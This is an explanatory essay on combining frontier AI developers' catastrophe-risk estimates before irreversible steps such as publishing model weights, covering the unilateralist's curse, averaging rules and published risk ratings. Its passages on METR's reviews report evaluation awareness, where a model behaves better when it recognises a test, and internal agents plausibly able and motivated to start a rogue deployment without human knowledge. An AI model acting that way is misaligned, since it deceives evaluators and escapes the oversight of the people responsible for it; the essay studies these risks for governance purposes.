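# How to combine rival AI developers' risk estimates before an irreversible step

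## What problem would pooling risk estimates solve?

Pooling risk estimates means combining several parties' probabilities for the same event into a single number. Forecasters pool predictions of elections, and the nuclear industry has pooled rival estimates of earthquake hazard. Here the parties are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the event is a catastrophe that follows from an irreversible step. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is irreversible because anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

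A pooling rule is a formula for combining the developers' risk estimates, such as taking the average, the middle one, or the highest. The group then compares the result with a stop line, a probability at or above which it does not take the step. At present no such group exists, and each developer acts on its own estimate. This leads to too many irreversible steps, even if every developer is honest and wants only what is good for everyone.

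### One release, four developers

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Two rivals, Reflection and Mistral, had announced scores for their own models, but Meta released the weights of a stronger one before either of them (Lambert, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). Copies of such a model spread quickly. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of versions of open models on the hosting site Hugging Face from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that once a developer releases weights "they cannot be withdrawn".

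Muse Spark Open may well be harmless, but the problem is that, according to Transformer, the decision to release rests solely on the developer's own judgment. The survey in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta keeps a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing security and performance. Another company might draw the line elsewhere.

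AI developers disagree about the risks of open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories of a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, and describes Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. The signatories argue, in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. A capable model, he says, might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it would take years. He wants tests before release to settle the matter. Until they do, well-informed companies can reach very different risk estimates for the same model.

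Suppose four developers hold equally capable models and any of them could publish its weights. They put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%, and all four accept a stop line of 1%, at or above which a release is unacceptable. Call this Example A. The developers at 0.1% and 0.5% think the release acceptable and the other two do not. The release happens, because any developer can act alone and those that hold back can't stop the rest. This means that only the lowest estimate affects the outcome. The release would still happen if only the 0.1% developer were in favour, or if the most worried developer raised its estimate from 10% to 90%.

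### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this pattern the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, and his judgment alone decided the outcome.

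Their model is short. There are *N* agents, each able to take some initiative whose true value to the world is *V*\*. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each agent forms an estimate equal to *V*\* plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too high as too low. An agent goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. Now let the initiative be a bad one, so that *V*\* is negative. Each agent has some probability *p* of a large enough error to think it good. The probability that no agent makes that mistake is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the probability that at least one does is

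*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The probability that at least one agent wrongly goes ahead approaches 1 as the number of agents, *N*, grows, unless the errors have some maximum size that is too small to make the initiative look good. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Unlike bidders seeking a profit, their agents all want the common good and disagree only about what would serve it.

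When each developer decides alone, the group almost never misses a good step, because someone will take it unless every developer misjudges it. Bad steps often go ahead, because a single developer's misjudgment is enough.

### Odds, logarithms and a second example

Applying the model to risk estimates requires three terms. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11, and a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. For small risks, the odds and the probability are nearly equal.

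The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power of ten that gives it, so the logarithm of 0.01 is −2 and that of 0.001 is −3. Each unit on a logarithmic scale is a factor of ten. This suits small risks, because people who misjudge them tend to be wrong by some multiple. On an ordinary scale, 0.1% and 1% are very close together and 10% is far from both. On a log scale the two gaps are equal, which is closer to how a safety engineer would see them. The four developers in Example A have log odds of about −3.0, −2.3, −2.0 and −0.95.

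The standard deviation measures how far values typically are from their average. For the log odds in Example A it is 0.85, or a factor of about seven in the odds. If errors follow a bell curve, 16% of them are more than one standard deviation below the centre and 2.3% are more than two below.

In Example B, the true risk lies one standard deviation above the stop line on the log scale, so the right decision is to hold back. (With a stop line of 1% and the spread of Example A, the true risk would be about 7%.) Four developers estimate the risk, with independent, bell-shaped errors centred on the truth. A developer wrongly judges the step safe if its estimate is more than one standard deviation too low, which happens 15.9% of the time. The probability that all four judge correctly is 0.8413⁴ = 0.501, so the probability that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 49.9%. Bostrom and colleagues use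 the same numbers, with the sign reversed, to illustrate their model.

If the four developers instead average their log estimates and act on the result, their independent errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates, so with four it is half that of a single estimate. The stop line, which is one standard deviation below the truth for a single estimate, is two below it for the average. The average therefore falls below the line 2.3% of the time.

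| Developers | At least one wrongly goes ahead | Average of log estimates wrongly falls below the stop line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 75% | 0.2% |

Adding developers raises the chance that someone takes a step that is too risky if each acts alone, but lowers it if they pool their estimates. However, pooling also makes them more likely to hold back when the risk is acceptable. If the true risk were one standard deviation below the stop line, four developers acting alone would all wrongly hold back only 0.06% of the time, while the average of their estimates would wrongly stop them 2.3% of the time. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for an irreversible step, since a wrongly delayed release can still happen later.

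### Ways of lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent who cares about the common good and could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias towards action. They describe several ways to follow it.

The most obvious remedy is for agents to share their data and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. Often it doesn't, though, and some information is dangerous to share. An endnote to the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) points out that, in its model, if agents combined everything they know, their best joint estimate would be the average of their individual estimates. Within the model, pooling estimates therefore gives the same result as perfect deliberation.

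Agents who cannot talk to each other can still correct their own decisions. A sensible bidder at an auction shades a bid downwards, because winning will mean having valued the lot more highly than anyone else did. A developer could likewise reason that its decision matters only if all the others have held back, in which case they probably know something it doesn't. Assuming that the true values and the errors are equally spread, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, while each of two agents should require an estimate 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and each of four a full standard deviation. If the four developers in Example B added that last margin, each would err 2.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of them errs would fall from 50% to 8.8%. The margin is not always enough, since in Example A it would lower each developer's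 private threshold from 1% to about 0.14%, and the developer with an estimate of 0.1% would still publish.

The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses results from the theory of juries to show that acting on one's own impression cannot be a stable policy for rational agents. If everyone did so, the others' inaction would be strong evidence against acting, and each agent would do better not to act either. But if nobody acts whatever they believe, inaction carries no information, and agents with favourable impressions again have reason to act. The solution is to act only some of the time. With 15 agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each one with a favourable impression should act with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, such a group still takes a bad step 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all agents follow their impressions and 1.7% under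 a majority vote. It is also hard to imagine companies deciding on a release at random.

The last set of remedies leaves beliefs alone and changes who decides. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest agent may act, the group is no more biased towards action than that agent is, and the error rate in Example B drops from 50% to 16%. A majority vote does better because it draws on everyone's judgment. In their figures for five agents, it comes close to what an all-knowing agent would achieve. With four developers a vote can tie, as it does in Example A, so the rule for ties matters. In Example B, the group errs 1.4% of the time if going ahead takes three votes of four, and 12% of the time if two votes are enough. Comparing a pooled probability with a stop line avoids ties and, unlike a vote, takes account of how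 worried each developer is. Requiring every developer to agree has the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer then decides alone.

### Does the curse need lifting?

Another remedy is to defer to existing institutions, which Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks already correct for much of the curse. He accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks a chemist with a promising but possibly harmful molecule should send it on to the next stage, because drug development has many later stages meant to catch harm. An entrepreneur should try ideas that most people think worthless, because the market will drop the bad ones cheaply. In such settings nobody needs to correct for optimism at the start. Armstrong makes exceptions for small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies, and says future AI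 fits all three. He adds that rare disasters leave little data, so estimates of them rely on models, different actors reach very different views, and "the curse bites harder". The hundredfold spread in Example A is meant to represent that situation.

Ten years later, open-weight release still seems to fit his exceptions. Amodei sees the US government moving towards testing before release, but says testing would have to be global to be effective. Bostrom and colleagues had noted the same problem with national laws, which shift the unilateralist's curse from individual actors to countries. The country with the most optimistic view permits the step, and the others bear the consequences.

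Another objection is that acting alone has mostly been good for the world. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be a false alarm, along with Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. The post argues that punishment, loyalty and conformity already restrain people too much, and that a general principle of deference would restrain them further. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, writing that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history. But they suggest that people remember the successes better than the failures, and that in more deferential ages the curse may have offset a strong bias against acting alone. The 2013 version adds that centuries of gambles on new knowledge may amount to one large bet that succeeded by luck.

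The examples of Petrov and Semmelweis are weaker support for taking an irreversible step alone than they seem. Petrov refused to set such a step in motion. Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands, which they could have stopped doing if he had been wrong. A commenter on the post adds that technology increasingly lets one actor cause irreversible worldwide effects. There is also little sign of the old deference among AI companies, whose business Lambert calls "cut-throat".

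Bostrom and colleagues observed in 2013 that a norm of conformity also helps groups that ought *not* to coordinate well, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, and this worry applies to AI developers too. Four dominant AI companies that agree on which models nobody may publish would gain real power over everyone else, and the signatories of Nvidia's letter already object to leaving critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Pooling probabilities requires less coordination than that, because the companies need only share a number and respect a threshold. Another commenter on the post proposed a motto for this division of labour: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The companies could do this for one narrow class of steps while competing on everything else.

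### Random error, selection and shared bias

Three different things can make the deciding estimate too low, and pooling deals with them very differently.

Random error is the scatter of each developer's estimate around the truth. For example, one team may happen to run the test that shows the danger while another does not. If the errors are independent, pooling four estimates halves this scatter and pooling sixteen cuts it to a quarter, but no finite number removes it.

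Optimism from selection arises because the lowest estimate decides, even if no developer is optimistic by temperament. The lowest of four unbiased estimates is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the truth. In Example B that puts it almost exactly on the stop line, which is why the group errs half the time. With a spread like that of Example A, the deciding estimate would typically be more than seven times too low. Pooling removes this optimism completely, because the lowest estimate no longer has a special role, but only if the developers abide by the result. If one of them contributes its number and then follows its own estimate anyway, the selection returns. Bostrom and colleagues suggest leaving such a party out of the vote, which would be fair to the others but would not stop it from acting.

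Pooling does not remove shared bias, which is an error in the same direction in every estimate. The 2013 paper treats general optimism as a separate problem, "unrelated to the curse", because it would mislead a single agent just as well. Suppose that every developer in Example B reads the risk one standard deviation too low, perhaps because they all rely on tests that miss the same danger. Their estimates then centre on the stop line instead of the truth, and the average errs 50% of the time, even with a hundred developers. Biases that differ between developers partly cancel. For example, a company that sells access to closed models gains if others keep their weights private, while a company that builds its business on open models gains if others release them.

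One shared bias comes from who is in the group. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who judged the enterprise too dangerous and so never acquired the ability. A pool of frontier developers has this flaw, since a company that thought frontier models were a terrible idea would not be training them. Outside forecasters could correct for this bias if the developers included them.

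Pooling corrects developers' beliefs about risk, but it cannot remove their self-interest. A developer may believe the risk is 10% and publish anyway, because it keeps the profits while everyone bears the harm. The developers would also have to agree separately on where to set the stop line, because that depends on how large a chance of catastrophe the benefits of a release are worth, as well as on the probability itself.

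For developers who share a stop line and keep to it, the gain from pooling in Example B is a fall from 50% to 2.3%, assuming their errors are independent. Developers that train similar models and test them in similar ways will make some of the same mistakes, and the more of their error they share, the smaller the gain.

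## What do frontier developers say about risk now, and can it be pooled?

Unlike the developers in Example A, who each had a percentage to contribute, real developers describe risk in words and categories. Anthropic has gone furthest, with a series of reports that rate the risk from its own models as "very low" or "low". None of the main US developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) appears to have published a numerical probability of catastrophe for a particular release, training run or internal use of a model. Before developers could pool their estimates, they would have to agree on what event they were estimating and then each give a probability for it.

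### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's main series of ratings concerns misalignment, which means a model acting in ways its developer would reject. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report as practice for later obligations. Anthropic then published a *Risk Report* in February 2026, an *Alignment Risk Update* in April and a second *Risk Report* in August.

| Published | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
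|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions by the models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Harmful autonomous actions by Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

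In February Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risk of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty.

Even one company's successive ratings do not describe quite the same event, although the ratings in the table seem to rise steadily. In February, Anthropic's definition of sabotage included harm that a model does inadvertently. In April, Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes". It also excluded harm through outside customers because few of them had access to the model, and this second exclusion cut the list of specific pathways to catastrophe from eight to six.

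The change to "low" in August is also ambiguous. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and a September system card from Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after those incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the arguments in the August report support "very low" and that Anthropic chose "low" out of caution. Uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.01%, but sees a 10% chance that it is 1%, should report about 0.11%, eleven times the figure they think most likely. If Anthropic had given a number, readers could see how far its estimate had moved.

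Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk its models posed at the time of its February report, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic had not considered those platforms when it wrote the report. It thinks the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but takes it as a sign that other unknown problems are more likely. Any developer's estimate has this weakness, because it is based on the safeguards the developer believes it has.

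None of these ratings comes with a threshold for stopping. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and remaining a frontier developer lets it do beneficial things. A group could not pool such verdicts, because each one mixes the risk with the company's view of its own usefulness.

### The other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sorts models by capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels describe a model before safeguards, while Anthropic uses "low" to describe the risk that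 remains after them. The same model could therefore be "High" on OpenAI's scale and "low" on Anthropic's without the companies disagreeing.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta lists catastrophic scenarios and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of them. If it would, the risk is "critical" and Meta stops development. If the model would help substantially without being enough, the risk is "high" and Meta does not release it. Meta attached no probabilities to these categories, saying that the science of evaluation was not robust enough for definitive quantitative measures.

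Elon Musk's company xAI sets numerical limits in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. For example, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The framework gives no way to convert this test threshold into a probability of catastrophe. It is also unclear who at xAI would produce such an estimate, since thezvi relays a remark by Musk that the company has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety.

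### Percentages from company leaders

The leaders of these companies give percentages. Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, and Musk has put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10 to 20%. These figures cannot be pooled to estimate the risk of a particular release, because they cover everything that all companies and governments might do, over a period that neither man specified.

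They are still useful as a consistency check. If 100 independent steps shared a 25% risk equally, each would carry about 0.29%. A leader who believes the 25% figure and thinks every step so far carried a 0.01% risk must expect most of the danger to come from later steps or from other companies. That may well be Amodei's view. As thezvi points out, the August report rates only the misalignment risk from present models, including ways they could corrupt future ones.

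The same distinction explains how Anthropic can publish a rating of "low" while others are alarmed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that a public statement highlighting the company's risk-taking has more than 1,000 signatories. In the filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic warned that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Such warnings list what could go wrong but leave investors to judge how likely it is.

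### METR's outside reviews

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. It agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried most about evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. It also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

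METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is not available before an irreversible step. The closest substitute is to offer the model first as a hosted service, which the developer can withdraw, and to consider publishing the weights only after some months of use.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had based this partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report, but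 it accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report separately. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning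 threshold.

METR's repeated agreement is less reassuring than it seems. A developer who put the risk at 0.01% and a reviewer who put it at 0.5%, fifty times higher, might both accept "low". If both sides had given numbers, readers would know whether METR's criticisms of the evidence had changed its estimate. In its November review, METR accepted "low" while doubting that the models were still below the warning threshold, which suggests that the word can cover a wide range of estimates.

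METR has also run a pilot assessment with four developers at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents in use inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them, and studied the models' capabilities, their alignment and the monitoring around them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

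This is the closest thing so far to a common risk assessment, because METR applied one definition of the danger to four companies over the same month. But pooling requires several parties' views of the same step, and METR gave only its own view of four companies. Words like "plausibly" and "low" are also hard to average.

### How low is "low"?

Research on verbal probability suggests that developers would introduce large errors if they tried to agree on what their words mean and convert them into numbers. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who had headed the CIA's office of estimates, recalled a 1951 intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant about a 65% chance of an attack, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

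Errors are larger for rare events. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients about the Side Effects of Medicines*, gave patients at a heart clinic the risk of a side effect either as a word or as a percentage. Patients told that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare", meaning 0.04%, estimated their chance of getting it at 18% on average. Those given the percentage estimated 2.1%, which is still about fifty times too high. AI developers' staff would presumably do better than patients, but the study shows that a word for a very small risk can leave readers wrong by a factor of hundreds.

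Readers also interpret these words in line with what they already believe. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found that people's readings of the panel's probability words varied widely and were associated with their ideology and views on climate change. Similarly, an AI developer whose business depends on open weights might read a rival's "low" as "negligible", while a more worried developer might read it as "several per cent".

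The climate panel publishes a table that gives each of its likelihood terms a numerical range. A later study by Budescu and colleagues, covering 24 countries, found that printing the range next to the term brings readers closer to the intended meaning. But the panel's table is too coarse for a stop line of 1%. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%, so every acceptable release would fall into it, whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. Developers would need a scale with divisions at 0.1%, 0.01% and below, and asking for the number would be simpler.

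The best argument for describing risk in words is that a precise figure for an unprecedented event may suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A developer can address this by giving a range along with its best estimate. It can't avoid numbers altogether, though, because if it agrees to stop at a 1% risk and then publishes its model's weights, it has acted as if the risk were below 1%, whatever words it used. Companies may also prefer words because a published percentage for catastrophe would alarm customers and draw lawyers' attention, but they could share their figures with the pool in confidence.

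### Agreeing on the event

Risk estimates are only worth combining if they measure the same thing. The most basic disagreement is over what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's framework refers to thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The kinds of danger also differ. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity as a separate category, while thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves it out of its core threat models.

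Some ratings concern a catastrophe only indirectly. Anthropic worries about sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely, and a footnote gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. Suppose the background chance of a global catastrophe is 10%. Sabotage that raised it by half would add 5 percentage points, so a 1% chance of such sabotage adds 0.05 points to the risk of catastrophe. One developer might report the 1% and another the 0.05%. They would agree completely, yet the average of their figures would be just over 0.5%, which neither believes is the chance of sabotage or the added risk of catastrophe.

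The period a risk estimate covers matters because published weights remain public. If a release carries a risk of 0.2% a year, the risk over ten years is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%. Under a 1% stop line, a developer estimating risk over one year would accept the release, but a developer estimating it over ten years would not.

Anthropic's risk ratings depend on safeguards that require it to control the model. It monitors use inside the company, blocks dangerous requests with filters, and guards the weights against theft. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer rely on any of these measures. A "low" rating for a model available only through the company's servers is therefore no evidence that publishing the same model would be low-risk.

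Whether to count total risk or added risk is harder to settle. Anthropic considers both. Its "marginal" risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and its "absolute" risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. The marginal figure makes sense for a company that can't influence its rivals, but it can mislead a group. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% once one model of a given strength is public and 1.05% once four are. If each of four developers expects the other three to publish, each can truthfully report that its release adds no more than 0.05 percentage points. All four estimates are far below the stop line, so all four companies publish and together create a 1.05% risk.

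A group that decides jointly should therefore compare a world in which the release goes ahead with one in which no member publishes a comparable model. Each developer could answer two questions:

- If the developer publishes the weights of this model in January, with its planned safeguards, what is the chance that AI contributes decisively to an event that kills more than 10,000 people within ten years?
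- What is the chance of the same event if no member of the group publishes a model this capable in that time?

The difference between the two answers is the risk that the step adds. Asking both questions also shows why developers disagree, because one may think the model is dangerous while another thinks the world is dangerous with or without it. The threshold of 10,000 deaths is arbitrary, and a group could choose another as long as everyone uses the same one.

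Finally, the developers would have to estimate the risk of each other's steps as well as their own. Anthropic has described its own models and safeguards at length, but it presumably knows much less about Meta's. If each developer rates only its own release, the group has four estimates of four different events, which can't be pooled. The developer that wants to publish would have to show the others its test results or let an outside evaluator summarise them. METR's experience with the automated research section suggests that the summary has to include the weaknesses of the evidence, since anyone who read only the developer's conclusion would have missed them.

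### Existing channels

Part of what developers would need to pool their risk estimates already exists. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This would be a natural way to circulate test results before a release, but the agreement does not call for probability estimates.

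Outside evaluators are the other channel. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. The terms for evaluators already seem to be improving. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic announced the new arrangements and did not have the access it described. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR had the right to disclose that information had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it.

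An evaluator with staff inside several companies could ask each the same two questions, collect the answers in confidence, and report back only the pooled figure, so no company would have to reveal its own estimate to competitors. This would not cover every developer, since xAI did not take part in METR's study and did not belong to the Forum when its members signed the agreement in 2025.

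## Should small probabilities be averaged directly, averaged as odds, or replaced by the median?

An evaluator needs a rule for combining the four estimates in Example A (0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%) into one number, and the three most common rules don't all lead to the same decision. Averaging the probabilities gives 2.9%, which is above the 1% stop line, so the group would hold back. Averaging the log odds gives 0.86% and taking the median gives 0.75%, so under either of those rules the release would go ahead.

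### The three rules

For four developers with estimates *p*₁ to *p*₄, the average of probabilities is

*P* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄) / 4.

Statisticians call it the linear pool. In Example A the sum is 11.6%, and a quarter of that is 2.9%.

The average of log odds takes three steps. First, turn each estimate into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). Then multiply the four odds together and take the fourth root, which gives the same result as averaging their logarithms. Finally, turn the pooled odds back into a probability:

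*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × *o*₃ × *o*₄)^(1/4), and *P* = *O* / (1 + *O*).

The log odds in Example A average −2.06, which corresponds to odds of 0.0087 and a probability of 0.86%.

The median is the middle estimate. With an even number of developers, it is by convention halfway between the two middle estimates, which here is 0.75%. The halfway point depends on the scale. If the middle estimates were 0.3% and 3%, it would be 1.65% on the ordinary scale and 0.96% on the log odds scale, which are on opposite sides of the stop line.

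For probabilities near 50%, the choice of method hardly matters. If four forecasters put the chance of an election result at 30%, 40%, 50% and 70%, averaging the probabilities and averaging the log odds both give about 47.5%, and the median is 45%. The two averages agree because log odds rise almost in a straight line through this range. Close to zero, log odds change much faster. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% moves the base-ten log odds by 0.3, while going from 50% to 50.1% moves them by less than 0.002.

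For small probabilities, the gap between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds grows with the spread of the estimates. Suppose a large group's log odds follow a bell curve centred on a risk of 0.01%. If the standard deviation is a factor of two, averaging the probabilities gives a risk about 1.3 times as high as averaging the log odds. The ratio rises to 1.8 for a factor of three and 14 for a factor of ten. The choice of rule therefore matters little when developers roughly agree, but a lot when they disagree widely about a small risk.

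### One survey, two headlines

The best-known figures for expert opinion on catastrophic AI risk show the same effect. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. When asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, 1,321 of them gave answers with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as what AI researchers think.

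Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers a newer round of the survey, for which the organisers collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The mean on the same question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Measured by the mean, opinion barely moved in a year, but measured by the median, concern doubled.

I trust the median's doubling less than the mean's small rise. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a median can stay the same for years and then jump when a few respondents change their minds. When the organisers combined three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. A pool of four or five developers could have the same problem, because one middle estimate might determine the result.

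The rules give more similar results when people think the risk is near one half. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put a similar question to 89 people attending a talk at Harvard about the danger of AI. Before the talk, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The choice between median and mean therefore makes little difference for this group, though its level of concern tells us little about the wider public because its members chose to attend.

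None of these surveys offers an estimate that developers could use for a release, since they ask about all future AI.

### How one extreme estimate can decide the result

In Example A, the 10% estimate makes up 86% of the sum used to average the probabilities, so the other three developers' estimates barely affect the result. The average of log odds is more balanced, but it can fall a long way if one developer reports a very low figure.

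| Estimates | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 2.9% | 0.86% | 0.75% |
| Lowest estimate is 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.15% | 0.75% |
| Lowest estimate is 0.2% instead of 0.1% | 2.9% | 1.02% | 0.75% |
| Highest estimate is 90% instead of 10% | 22.9% | 2.5% | 0.75% |
| Highest estimate is 1% instead of 10% | 0.65% | 0.47% | 0.75% |

When the most optimistic developer lowers its estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the average of probabilities falls only from 2.9% to 2.875%, while the probability from averaging log odds falls by a factor of nearly six. The third row is more troubling for log odds, because the group would hold back if the most optimistic developer said 0.2% and go ahead if it said 0.1%, and probably no developer could tell those two risks apart.

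Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness, because in a small group it comes close to deferring to the most pessimistic member. With four developers, the average can't be lower than a quarter of the highest estimate, so under a 1% limit, any developer who reports 4% or more stops the release, whatever the others report. With ten developers, it would take an estimate of 10%.

The median resists both kinds of outlier, but only by ignoring how far the other estimates are from it. It stays at 0.75% whether the most worried developer estimates 1% or 99%. With an odd number of developers, comparing the median with a stop line gives the same result as a majority vote, so the median loses the advantage that a pooled probability was supposed to have over voting.

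### The case for log odds

In Example B, we assumed that each developer's log odds scatter around the truth in a bell curve. If they do, averaging log odds is the natural rule, and averaging probabilities overstates the risk, because a tenfold overestimate raises the average far more than a tenfold underestimate lowers it.

Because it overstates the risk, the average of probabilities stops safe releases more often. Suppose the true risk is one standard deviation below the stop line, or about 0.14%, and the estimates are spread as in Example A. The average of log odds would wrongly stop the release 2.3% of the time. The average of probabilities would do so at least 16% of the time, because at least one of the four developers would report 4% or more that often. The average of probabilities is safer when the release is dangerous, since it is never below the average of log odds as long as every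 estimate is under 50%.

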